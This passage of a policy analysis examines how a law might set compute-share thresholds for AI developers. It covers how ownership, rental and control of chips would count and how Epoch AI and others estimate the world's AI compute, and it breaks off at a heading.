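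Measuring the share is harder than measuring a training run, because the regulator also needs the world total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named owner. A regulator relying on public data could miss owners with shares above 1 per cent among the remaining chips, which make up about 22 per cent of the total.

### Small holders and advertising companies

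Suppose a start-up rents 32,000 H100s for three months and trains a model with just over 10^26 FLOP. It never holds more than 0.16 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute, and it holds almost none after the lease ends. Californian law would class it as a frontier developer, but a 1 per cent share rule would place no obligations on it, whatever the model can do.

Lowering the cut-off to include this start-up would bring in many companies that train no frontier models. One solution is to require developers to report if they have either a large share of the world's AI compute or a large training run. The training threshold would then cover companies that have a small share but train large models, and the share threshold would matter only for companies whose individual runs stayed below the training threshold.

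The opposite error is to cover companies that have many chips but no frontier model. A company that held 400,000 H100e, 2 per cent of the total, and used them to choose which advertisements people see would have duties designed for developers of powerful general-purpose models. Real companies combine model development with other uses of compute. Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses slightly under half of Google's compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Google rents much of the rest to other firms or assigns it to other internal purposes.

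The regulator still has a reason to ask the advertising company for information, because the company could reassign its chips, if they are suitable, and train a model with about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A short annual report on how the chips are used would show whether it had done so. A licensing duty would be much harder to justify, because the company has no frontier model to license. The law could exclude chips used for advertising, but the regulator would then have to check what each company's machines were running, which is more intrusive than counting them.

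### Equal growth

Shares do not change if everyone grows at the same rate. When every holder's compute rises by a factor of k, the world total rises by k as well:

(k × c) ÷ (k × C) = c ÷ C

A company with 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025 would hold 0.5 per cent of the world total. If all holdings grew by a factor of 2.5 each year for two years, it would have 625,000 H100e out of 125 million, which is still 0.5 per cent. The largest training run it could complete in 90 days would grow from about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to 1.9 × 10^27, nearly twenty times the Californian threshold. The 1 per cent cut-off would rise from 200,000 H100e to 1.25 million.

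A frontier-connected threshold has a similar weakness when all training runs grow together, but it would always apply to the largest model, whereas a share threshold might apply to nobody. If 200 companies each held 0.5 per cent of world compute, they could all train models far more powerful than any that exists today without having to report.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the law is for. A legislature has good reason to measure relative size if it worries that one company might dominate AI or outrun every rival and regulator. Relative size matters less if the concern is biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a hundred competitors have one too, and arguably harder to control. The legislature could address this by adding an absolute minimum, such as 200,000 H100e, above which duties apply whatever the company's share. But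 the number of companies covered could then grow without limit, and preventing that is the main advantage of a share over a fixed threshold.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want duties to depend on the developer as a whole, but would identify large developers by their spending. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In their sample text, a company qualifies if it spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research and development means developing or training advanced models on extensive and varied data to produce broad abilities comparable to human thought. They estimate that five to ten US firms develop frontier AI.

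They offer this wording as an illustration. A legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures, covering either companies that meet at least one or only those that meet both. They also describe a hybrid in which duties cover the whole company once it has trained a single model with 10^26 FLOP, or at a compute cost of at least $100 million. The training and revenue tests in California and New York partly resemble this hybrid.

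Their first objection to using training compute is that it is unclear what to count. If a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, lawmakers must decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model kept learning after release, they would also have to decide whether every use of it was training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also report that industry observers put the later stages of training at 10 to 20 per cent of a model's total compute by mid-2025, compared with an earlier standard estimate of about 1 per cent. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer near the threshold could choose the accounting that kept its model below it.

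They add that some dangers do not come from a single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It may also combine models that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Duties that apply to the whole company can address these dangers, which is the best argument for a trigger based on a company's total compute.

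Spending is easier to measure than a share of world compute, because a company can find the figure in its own accounts and nobody needs to estimate a world total. The definition of covered work excludes advertising systems and cloud companies that only rent out chips. If every company's spending grew at the same rate, the threshold would still cover any company whose spending had passed $1 billion. But because the threshold is a fixed sum, it could gradually cover companies well behind the leaders, much as the 10^25 FLOP threshold has. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need fewer updates than a training threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models, but they do not test this against past spending.

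Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They answer that courts and regulators already treat linked companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The second is that rules for the largest spenders would miss dangerous abilities if these spread to companies well behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies. A threshold set as a share of world compute would miss those companies too.

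An essay in Transformer supports using training compute, but only as a first filter, as do Heim and Koessler. It argues that training compute predicts performance better than a model's cost or number of users does, and that regulators can measure many of the alternatives only after release. The essay appeared before Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper and considers spending on one model, so it does not directly answer a proposal about a company's total budget. Its objection about timing does not apply to Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, which includes planned spending.

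For reasoning models such as o1, Transformer suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and perhaps for answering, or using several triggers at once. The essay calls this "a bit of a fudge". It would also complicate the count, which was one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaints.

LawAI, a legal research institute, defended numerical thresholds more generally in comments published in April 2025. It argued that governments use them in every other field and need them to keep rules proportionate, even though risk rarely changes sharply at a particular number.

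*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) emphasises that the burden is light, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do them once or twice a year. This is true of runs at the frontier, but not of all runs above 10^26 FLOP, the number of which Kumar and Manning expect to keep growing. To keep the burden this light, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold repeatedly or add a second test, such as the size of the developer.

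## Whose compute counts: owners, renters and users

To calculate a company's share of world compute, a regulator has to decide which chips count as the company's. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI owned almost none. But OpenAI rented compute, and by Epoch AI's median estimates it had slightly more available that December than Google DeepMind. Anthropic, which also rented nearly all its compute, came third, ahead of Meta's laboratory, even though Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e.

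### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Companies rarely say how many AI chips they have bought, so Epoch AI starts with its estimates of how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then divides them among the buyers. Some chips have an obvious owner. Until the end of 2025 Google kept all its TPU chips and Amazon kept its Trainium chips, though both companies rented them out. Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips, which provide most of the world's AI compute, are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers, some of whom buy through firms that assemble servers.

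Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Cloud companies accounted for about 45 per cent in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50 per cent in the quarters to January and July 2025. Epoch AI takes these companies to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta, which had no cloud business. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia gave a figure of slightly over 50 per cent for its top five customers, including Meta. Because this figure included Meta and the earlier ones did not, it meant that the five companies' combined share had fallen, from about 60 per cent earlier in 2025.

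Epoch AI divides this revenue among the five using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and by Omdia, a research firm. Bloomberg's percentages refer to all of Nvidia's revenue, including gaming chips, which Epoch AI assumes the hyperscalers do not buy. Data-centre products brought in about 88 per cent of revenue in 2024, so a buyer that accounted for 7 per cent of total revenue accounted for about 8 per cent of data-centre revenue.

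| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia: Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: the same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | none given | 125,000 | about 5% | 7–8% |

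Epoch AI had no analysts' split for the whole of 2025, so it adjusted the older one to agree with Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. That is unlikely, because AI was probably driving the spending up. With a share of 13 to 14 per cent, the part of Meta's capital spending that went on Nvidia chips rises slightly. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but said the vast majority of its spending went on computing equipment rather than land and buildings, so Epoch AI gave it somewhat more than half of Meta's share.

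A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because large buyers get a discount. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 per cent less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. If h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount, the number of chips they get per dollar, compared with the market average, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50 per cent, a 5 per cent discount gives a multiplier of 1.03 and a 10 per cent discount gives 1.06. Suppose Nvidia sold chips worth 1 million H100e outside China in one quarter and Meta provided 13 per cent of the revenue. With a multiplier of 1.04, Meta bought about 135,000 H100e (130,000 × 1.04). Epoch AI leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, because American hyperscalers don't need them.

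These inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and runs a simulation that repeatedly draws values from those ranges. It reports the median result and a 90 per cent interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Its estimate for Google's holding is 5 million H100e, with an interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. About three-quarters of that holding is TPUs, and Epoch AI warns that the usefulness of one H100e of compute varies with the chip and the task. The conversion to H100e is most accurate for training.

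Two companies' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt about which owns more compute. Epoch AI explains that part of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and an error in that figure moves every buyer's estimate in the same direction. This helps a threshold based on shares, because the error partly cancels out. If Nvidia had sold 10 per cent more compute than Epoch AI estimates, Meta's total would rise by 8 per cent and the world total by about 6.5 per cent, so Meta's share would rise only from 11.5 to 11.7 per cent.

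The estimates for 2025 are the least certain. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute that year as in 2024, so estimates of who owns much of the world's stock depend on percentages that Epoch AI reached through what it calls an "exercise in reconciliation". The evidence is better for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips and publishes its power capacity. Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's fleet implies revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion the company reported.

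Much larger errors than these could still leave all five buyers above a 1 per cent threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle, the smallest of the five, acquired just over 500,000 H100e from Nvidia in the first nine months of 2025. That alone is 2.5 per cent of the world total.

### Compute in use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five American developers used for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI counts a chip as used if the developer has it available, even if it is sometimes idle. The last column below divides each median by 16 million H100e, the approximate amount in operation worldwide at the end of 2025.

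| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of compute in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.8% |

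Together the five used about 38 per cent. The rest, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), probably went to smaller developers, to companies running freely available models, and to other kinds of AI such as video generation, robotics and systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

The figures rest on very different evidence, set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of models each year as Nvidia sold. As a check, it estimated OpenAI's compute from the $16.3 billion that the company reportedly spent on cloud services in 2025, and got 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which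 put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error because a competitor has reasons to distort such a number. Further evidence comes from an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, which held about 470,000 H100e.

For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to estimate how a much larger company divides its chips. It begins with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent had been installed and switched on:

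4.98 million × 0.69 ≈ 3.4 million H100e in operation

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud. Part of that half belongs with DeepMind, because business customers use DeepMind's Gemini models through the cloud service. Epoch AI puts this part at 35 per cent. It puts DeepMind's part of the other half, which also runs advertising, search and maps, at 57 per cent:

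(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

3.4 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Both percentages are largely guesses. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from 20 to 61 per cent of the cloud half and from 40 to 81 per cent of the internal half. The outside evidence conflicts. SemiAnalysis estimated that training for DeepMind alone took about 40 per cent of Google's compute. If that is right, this training and the compute that serves consumers could together use up the entire internal half, leaving nothing for advertising.

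SpaceXAI's interval is much narrower because nearly all its compute was in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX, which now owns the developer, has disclosed how many chips they contain. Its figures imply that at least 554,000 H100e were operating at the end of 2025. Epoch AI was unsure only whether part of another batch was already running and how much compute SpaceXAI rented elsewhere, which was probably between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e. The documentation gives a total of 635,000, slightly higher than the table's, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The top of that interval is 1.3 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for DeepMind.

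The AI laboratory's share of compute is hard to measure at Meta, as it is at Google, because Meta's recommendation systems run on the same kinds of chips as its language models. Epoch AI estimated that the laboratory probably had between 33 and 80 per cent of the company's operating compute. An outsider can count buildings and estimate their power supply, but cannot see which programs the chips are running. A regulator that wanted a good figure for either laboratory would have to ask the parent company.

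The ranking may also have changed since December 2025. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

### Chips with more than one claimant

SpaceX owned Colossus 1, and its own AI developer used the site until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 280,000 H100e, equal to 1.4 per cent of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, so a single rental can put a tenant over a 1 per cent threshold.

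The lease may end early. Under the original terms, described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice. The companies later enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in each company's filings. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, either side could have left by early November 2026. The new terms in Anthropic's October filing allow the earliest exits in April and May 2027. A regulator relying on the June prospectus would have expected that the chips could change hands five months sooner than the new terms allow.

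SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips, around 280,000 H100e, to Google from October 2026. So Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, is also a renter, and it rents out compute to Anthropic. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and passes some on to its own customers, so one chip may have an owner, a middleman and a user.

Joint ventures complicate the ownership count. SpaceX's AI business shares ownership of Colossus 2 with outside investors, and Meta will share its Hyperion data centre. Epoch AI credits all of Colossus 2 to the AI company for simplicity. It describes its ownership assignments as informal and advises against using its figures for financial analysis. A law would need a stricter rule, because the counting method can change a company's share. If two companies each own half of a site with 300,000 H100e, dividing the chips between them gives each 0.75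 per cent of the 2025 total, while counting the whole site for both gives each 1.5 per cent.

Some of the newest chips legally belong to companies that exist only to hold them. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, described one that bought Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. It had about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom, the company that supplies TPUs for Google, had guaranteed $29 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists five-year equipment leases from Broadcom with total rent of about $161 billion. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had expected Anthropic to buy TPUs outright and to own 10 to 20 per cent of those produced in 2026. If the leases cover the same chips, Anthropic does not count as their owner, although it can train the same models as if it had bought them.

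Anthropic's accounts show how much an ownership test would miss. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

### Models on another company's servers

A developer's models can also run on chips that it neither owns nor rents. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud servers, which OpenAI cannot switch to research. Epoch AI excludes these servers from OpenAI's total, but estimated in May that including them would add about 25 per cent, with 50 per cent as an upper limit. Adding 25 per cent would bring OpenAI to about 2.2 million H100e and raise its share of operating compute from 10.9 to 13.6 per cent.

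Anthropic has similar arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft but accounts for them differently. It pays for the compute and records all the revenue, then pays the cloud companies their share. Epoch AI follows the accounts, so its table includes this compute for Anthropic, where it is about a tenth of the total, but not for OpenAI. The published figures put OpenAI's compute at 1.5 times Anthropic's, but the ratio would be about 1.8 if Epoch AI counted the cloud companies' servers for both.

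Before 2026, OpenAI recorded a fifth of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and OpenAI now receives none of it. A law that assigned chips to whoever earned money from them would have removed Microsoft's servers from OpenAI's total that month, even though they still ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers.

### Counting the same chip twice

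If owners and users both report, rented chips are reported twice. This is harmless if the regulator keeps the two sets of reports separate, but adding them together would inflate the world total. Suppose 16 million H100e are in operation and tenants rent 6 million of them. Adding the tenants' reports to the owners' gives 22 million. A developer using 180,000 H100e would then appear to have 0.8 per cent of the world's compute instead of 1.1 per cent, and would wrongly fall below a 1 per cent threshold.

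Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting by assigning Nvidia chips to the company that owns or operates them, not to its tenants. That works for an index of hardware, but a regulator using only this method would miss developers that rent their chips. It needs a list of owners and a list of users that each add up to the world total, with any idle or unassigned chips on a separate line in the list of users.

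The limit of 99 companies above a 1 per cent threshold also depends on counting each chip once. If every chip counted for both an owner and a user, the shares would add up to 200 per cent, and the limit would rise to 199.

### Ownership, control or benefit

A law could assign each chip to the company that owns it, to the company that decides what it runs, or to the company that earns money from the models running on it. The three rules often give different answers:

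| Chips | Owner | Operational control | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 since Anthropic's lease began | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| TPUs that a financing vehicle leases to Anthropic | The vehicle | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft's servers running OpenAI's models, before April 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| The same servers since April 2026 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
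| Amazon's servers running Anthropic's models for Amazon's customers | Amazon | Unclear: Anthropic pays, Amazon hosts | Mostly Anthropic |

Ownership is the easiest to check, because sales records, accounts and loan documents all provide evidence of it, and it changes less often than use. But an owner that has leased out its chips cannot train a model on them until the lease ends. An ownership rule would impose duties on CoreWeave, which had the equivalent of about 850,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025 but rents its chips to other companies.

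A benefit rule would make a developer answer for all the compute that serves its model, on the grounds that people can misuse a model wherever it runs. But a training threshold already covers the developer of a large model, and applying it doesn't require tracing the servers. Benefit is also hard to measure. If a developer receives a fifth of the revenue, a regulator could count a fifth of the chips, all of them or none, and the companies could change the count by rewriting their contract. If a developer gives its model away, a benefit rule would not count the servers that other companies use to run it, because the developer earns nothing from them.

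Operational control fits the purpose of a share threshold best. A company with a great deal of compute is worth watching because it could use that compute to train a more capable model, and only the company that decides what the chips run can do this. Epoch AI draws on the same distinction when it notes that a developer may be unable to switch cloud companies' servers to research, though it treats the question as open and does not adopt control as a general rule.

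A control rule that applied to whole corporate groups would also remove much of the uncertainty about Google's share. The company had about 3.4 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, or 21 per cent of the world's operating compute. Excluding the cloud capacity that did not serve Gemini leaves about 2.3 million, or 14 per cent. DeepMind alone had about 10 per cent. The 14 per cent figure does not depend on how Google divided its internal chips between DeepMind and advertising, the least certain step in Epoch AI's calculation. It includes advertising chips, but Google could reassign those to DeepMind without outside permission.

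Control can change quickly, so the law would have to say when to measure it. A developer could rent 200,000 H100e for a 90-day training run and return them before an annual reporting date. Counting the most compute it controlled at any point in the year would prevent this. Legislators would also have to decide who controls a chip when a cloud company can take it back at short notice. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to balance its customer's needs against its own, including training its next model, Grok-5. The chips would count as Anthropic's during the lease. Once either company gave notice, the regulator would know up to 90 days in advance that they would return to SpaceX.

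## Estimating the world total

A company's share of world compute depends on both its own chips and the world total. Most manufacturers do not say how many AI chips they sell, so a regulator cannot look up the total. Analysts estimate it by adding up the clusters they know about or by working back from chipmakers' revenue.

### Counting clusters

Adding up known clusters gives a minimum for the world total. Satellite images and company statements can confirm that a site exists, but no list includes every site. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, the large data centres that Epoch tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI compute. An analyst has to guess how much the others hold.

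Amazon's Trainium2 chip shows how far such a guess can miss. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains, researchers estimated that two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 714,000 and 320,000 of these chips at the end of 2025. They assumed that the campuses held 70 to 85 per cent of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 chips. The midpoints of those ranges give:

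1.034 million ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.8 million chips

The full simulation gave 1.9 million, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. The first published estimate, in January 2026, was 2.5 million. Amazon announced in February that it had just over 1.4 million, and the researchers adopted that number in March, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. This lowered the world total by about 740,000 H100e, more than the 615,000 that SpaceXAI was using in December 2025.

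### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Working back from sales avoids the problem of hidden sites, because a chipmaker's accounts cover every chip it sold, whoever bought it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, relies mainly on this approach. The calculation has two steps for each model of chip:

number of chips = revenue from that model ÷ average price

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of that model ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

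Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking equipment. From February to October 2025, computing products brought in $111.0 billion of its $131.4 billion in data-centre revenue. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives told investors. It takes chip prices from press reports and analysts.

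The B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, works as an example. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* reproduces the database as it stood in January 2026. For the third quarter of 2025 it lists B300 sales worth $23.27 billion, at $43,000 a chip. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, and a B300 performs about 2.53 times as many:

$23.27 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

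541,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100e

The researchers calculated the database's dollar figure from the number of chips, so this calculation illustrates the method but cannot test it. The price is the weak point, since Epoch AI considers anything from $38,000 to $49,000 plausible for a B300 sold as part of a larger system. The same revenue would mean 1.55 million H100e at the lower price and 1.20 million at the higher one.

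Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures in late 2025 that provide a better test of Epoch AI's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the later Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. Both figures covered shipments to October and excluded China. Huang counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the comparable Blackwell figure is 3 million. The model's estimates were 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

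The two totals are close, at 7.0 and 6.8 million chips. But a Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100s, so the model's shortfall in Blackwell chips matters more than its excess of Hopper chips. Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million, 7 per cent less. The match on Hopper chips is also weaker evidence than it seems. In January 2026 the researchers found that their code had been using higher prices than they intended. After they corrected this, the model's estimate of Hopper chips exceeded Nvidia's disclosed figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the estimate back to almost the same number.

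Google's chips require more guesswork. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, reported $12.2 billion of AI chip and networking revenue in its 2024 financial year. About $8 billion to $8.5 billion of that came from custom AI chips. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google. TPUs had no market price, so Epoch AI estimates what each one costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

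price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

At a margin of 60 per cent, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. The researchers also have to decide which generations of TPU Google was buying in each quarter. In January 2026, on expert advice, they revised both the margins and the mix of generations, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5 per cent but their combined compute by 36 per cent. Even with an exact count of TPUs, an estimate of how much compute they add to the world total could therefore be far off.

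There is less evidence for other manufacturers. AMD does not regularly report AI chip sales separately from server processor sales, though it said AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. The researchers combine other analysts' estimates for Huawei, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. The low figure comes from the US Commerce Department and may include only chips made entirely in China.

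Epoch AI's latest total for all these manufacturers is about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in 2025. For most entries in the database, the upper end of the 90 per cent interval is about twice the lower end.

Published totals also go out of date quickly. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the first one, 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), but its Nvidia data ended in October 2025. A regulator using that total would have set a 1 per cent cut-off at 150,000 H100e, while the total for the end of December implied 200,000.

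Simple mistakes can also move the cut-off. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its data on chip owners, the total was about 1 million H100e too high until April 2026 because Oracle's Nvidia chips had not been subtracted from those of unnamed owners. A company with 205,000 H100e would have held 0.98 per cent of the uncorrected total and 1.03 per cent of the corrected one.

### When a chip counts

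Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a firm that builds servers. That firm assembles the machines and ships them to a data centre, where technicians install them. Epoch AI reports that in May 2025 CoreWeave needed about three months to put delivered hardware into paid use, and only weeks by the end of that year. These figures leave out the time chips spend with server builders.

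The figure of 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 assumes that the whole process takes one quarter, so that only chips sold by the end of September were running. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million. Suppose a company had 1 million H100e in operation at that date, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Meta's AI laboratory:

| When a chip enters the world total | World total (H100e) | The company's share | 1 per cent of the total (H100e) |
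|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | 20 million | 5.0% | 200,000 |
| One quarter after sale | 16 million | 6.25% | 160,000 |
| Two quarters after sale | 12 million | 8.3% | 120,000 |

A delay of a few months matters this much because so many of the world's AI chips are new. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies sales of about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, more than a fifth of everything sold since 2022. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and chips take t years to enter service, then:

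running total = total sold ÷ g^t

The stock roughly tripled in 2025. With g at 3, a six-month delay reduces 20 million to about 11.5 million, close to the figure in the table. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the same delay would leave 16.3 million running, and the choice of date would matter much less.

There is no direct count of running chips, so the correct delay between a chip's sale and its use is uncertain. Epoch AI uses a delay of one quarter as its reference case but acknowledges that it does not know exactly how much of the compute sold was running.

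The same rule applies to the company's own chips. If it had bought 1 million H100e and only 800,000 were running, it would have 5 per cent of the chips sold and 5 per cent of the 16 million in operation. Dividing its purchases by the operating total would give 6.25 per cent, which is a quarter too high. A company that bought all its chips in the last few weeks of the year would have a share of sales but might have no share of operating compute.

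Sales have an advantage for a legal definition because a regulator can trace them to company accounts. The 16 and 12 million totals combine the same sales figures with an assumption about delay, which adds a source of error. But they are closer to what companies could use on the date in question, which is a reason to use them in a law concerned with training runs already under way.

### Inventory, retired chips and missing chips

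The 20 million excludes finished chips that Nvidia and other manufacturers have not yet sold. This suits a total meant to describe usable compute, since unsold chips are not being used to train models. Researchers studying demand for components need to count those chips, because making them has already used up memory and factory capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that work therefore adjusts for changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories.

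A share threshold that covered unsold chips could apply to the manufacturer. Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, by Voronoi's figures, or about 228,000 a week. If it held one week's output in storage, it would have more than 1 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold. The law would need to exempt stock awaiting delivery to avoid placing duties meant for AI developers on Nvidia.

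Epoch AI does not subtract broken or retired chips. AI chips probably last between three and six years, so some of those sold in 2022 may already be gone. That hardly affects the total for 2025. Chips sold before 2024 account for about 1.6 million H100e in the database, with only 280,000 from 2022. If owners had scrapped all the pre-2024 chips, the total would fall to 18.4 million, and a holding of 1 million H100e would rise from 5.0 to 5.4 per cent of the total. Retirements would matter more if sales stopped growing, because old chips would then make up more of the stock.

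The database, and therefore the estimate, leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, Intel's Gaudi chips and those of smaller firms such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips together probably provide less than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, but it bases this partly on general knowledge of the industry and calls some of its research shallow. If they provided 10 per cent, the world total would be 22.2 million H100e and the example holding's share would fall to 4.5 per cent.

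The omission could distort one company's share more than the world total. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each nominally about equal to an H100. It probably sold far fewer, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory that year. But if one company had bought 250,000, it would have held about 1.2 per cent of the world's AI compute without appearing in the data.

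The database also excludes the chips in gaming computers and cars. Some people do small-scale AI work on gaming chips, but data-centre products have brought in close to 90 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in recent years, and gaming chips are less suited to large models.

### Chips smuggled to China

The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 H100e, which supports the bottom of that range. The rest is an estimate of smuggling that nobody detected.

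In an earlier study, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may have exaggerated, and chips already sold would not appear in the listings.

Nvidia has sold about 380,000 H100e of the chips it designed for China under the export rules (the A800, H800 and H20) since 2022, according to the January version of the sales database. The median estimate of smuggled Nvidia compute is about 1.7 times that amount.

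Smuggling should barely change the world total. Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold the chips to their first buyer, so the 20 million already includes them. Smuggling does change national shares, because each chip added to China's total must be subtracted from another country's. Epoch AI says that 300,000 H100e would be about a quarter of what China obtained legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources, or 6 per cent of the world total. With smuggled chips included, China's share rises to 9.3 per cent at the median estimate, and could be from 7.5 to 14 per cent.

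### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

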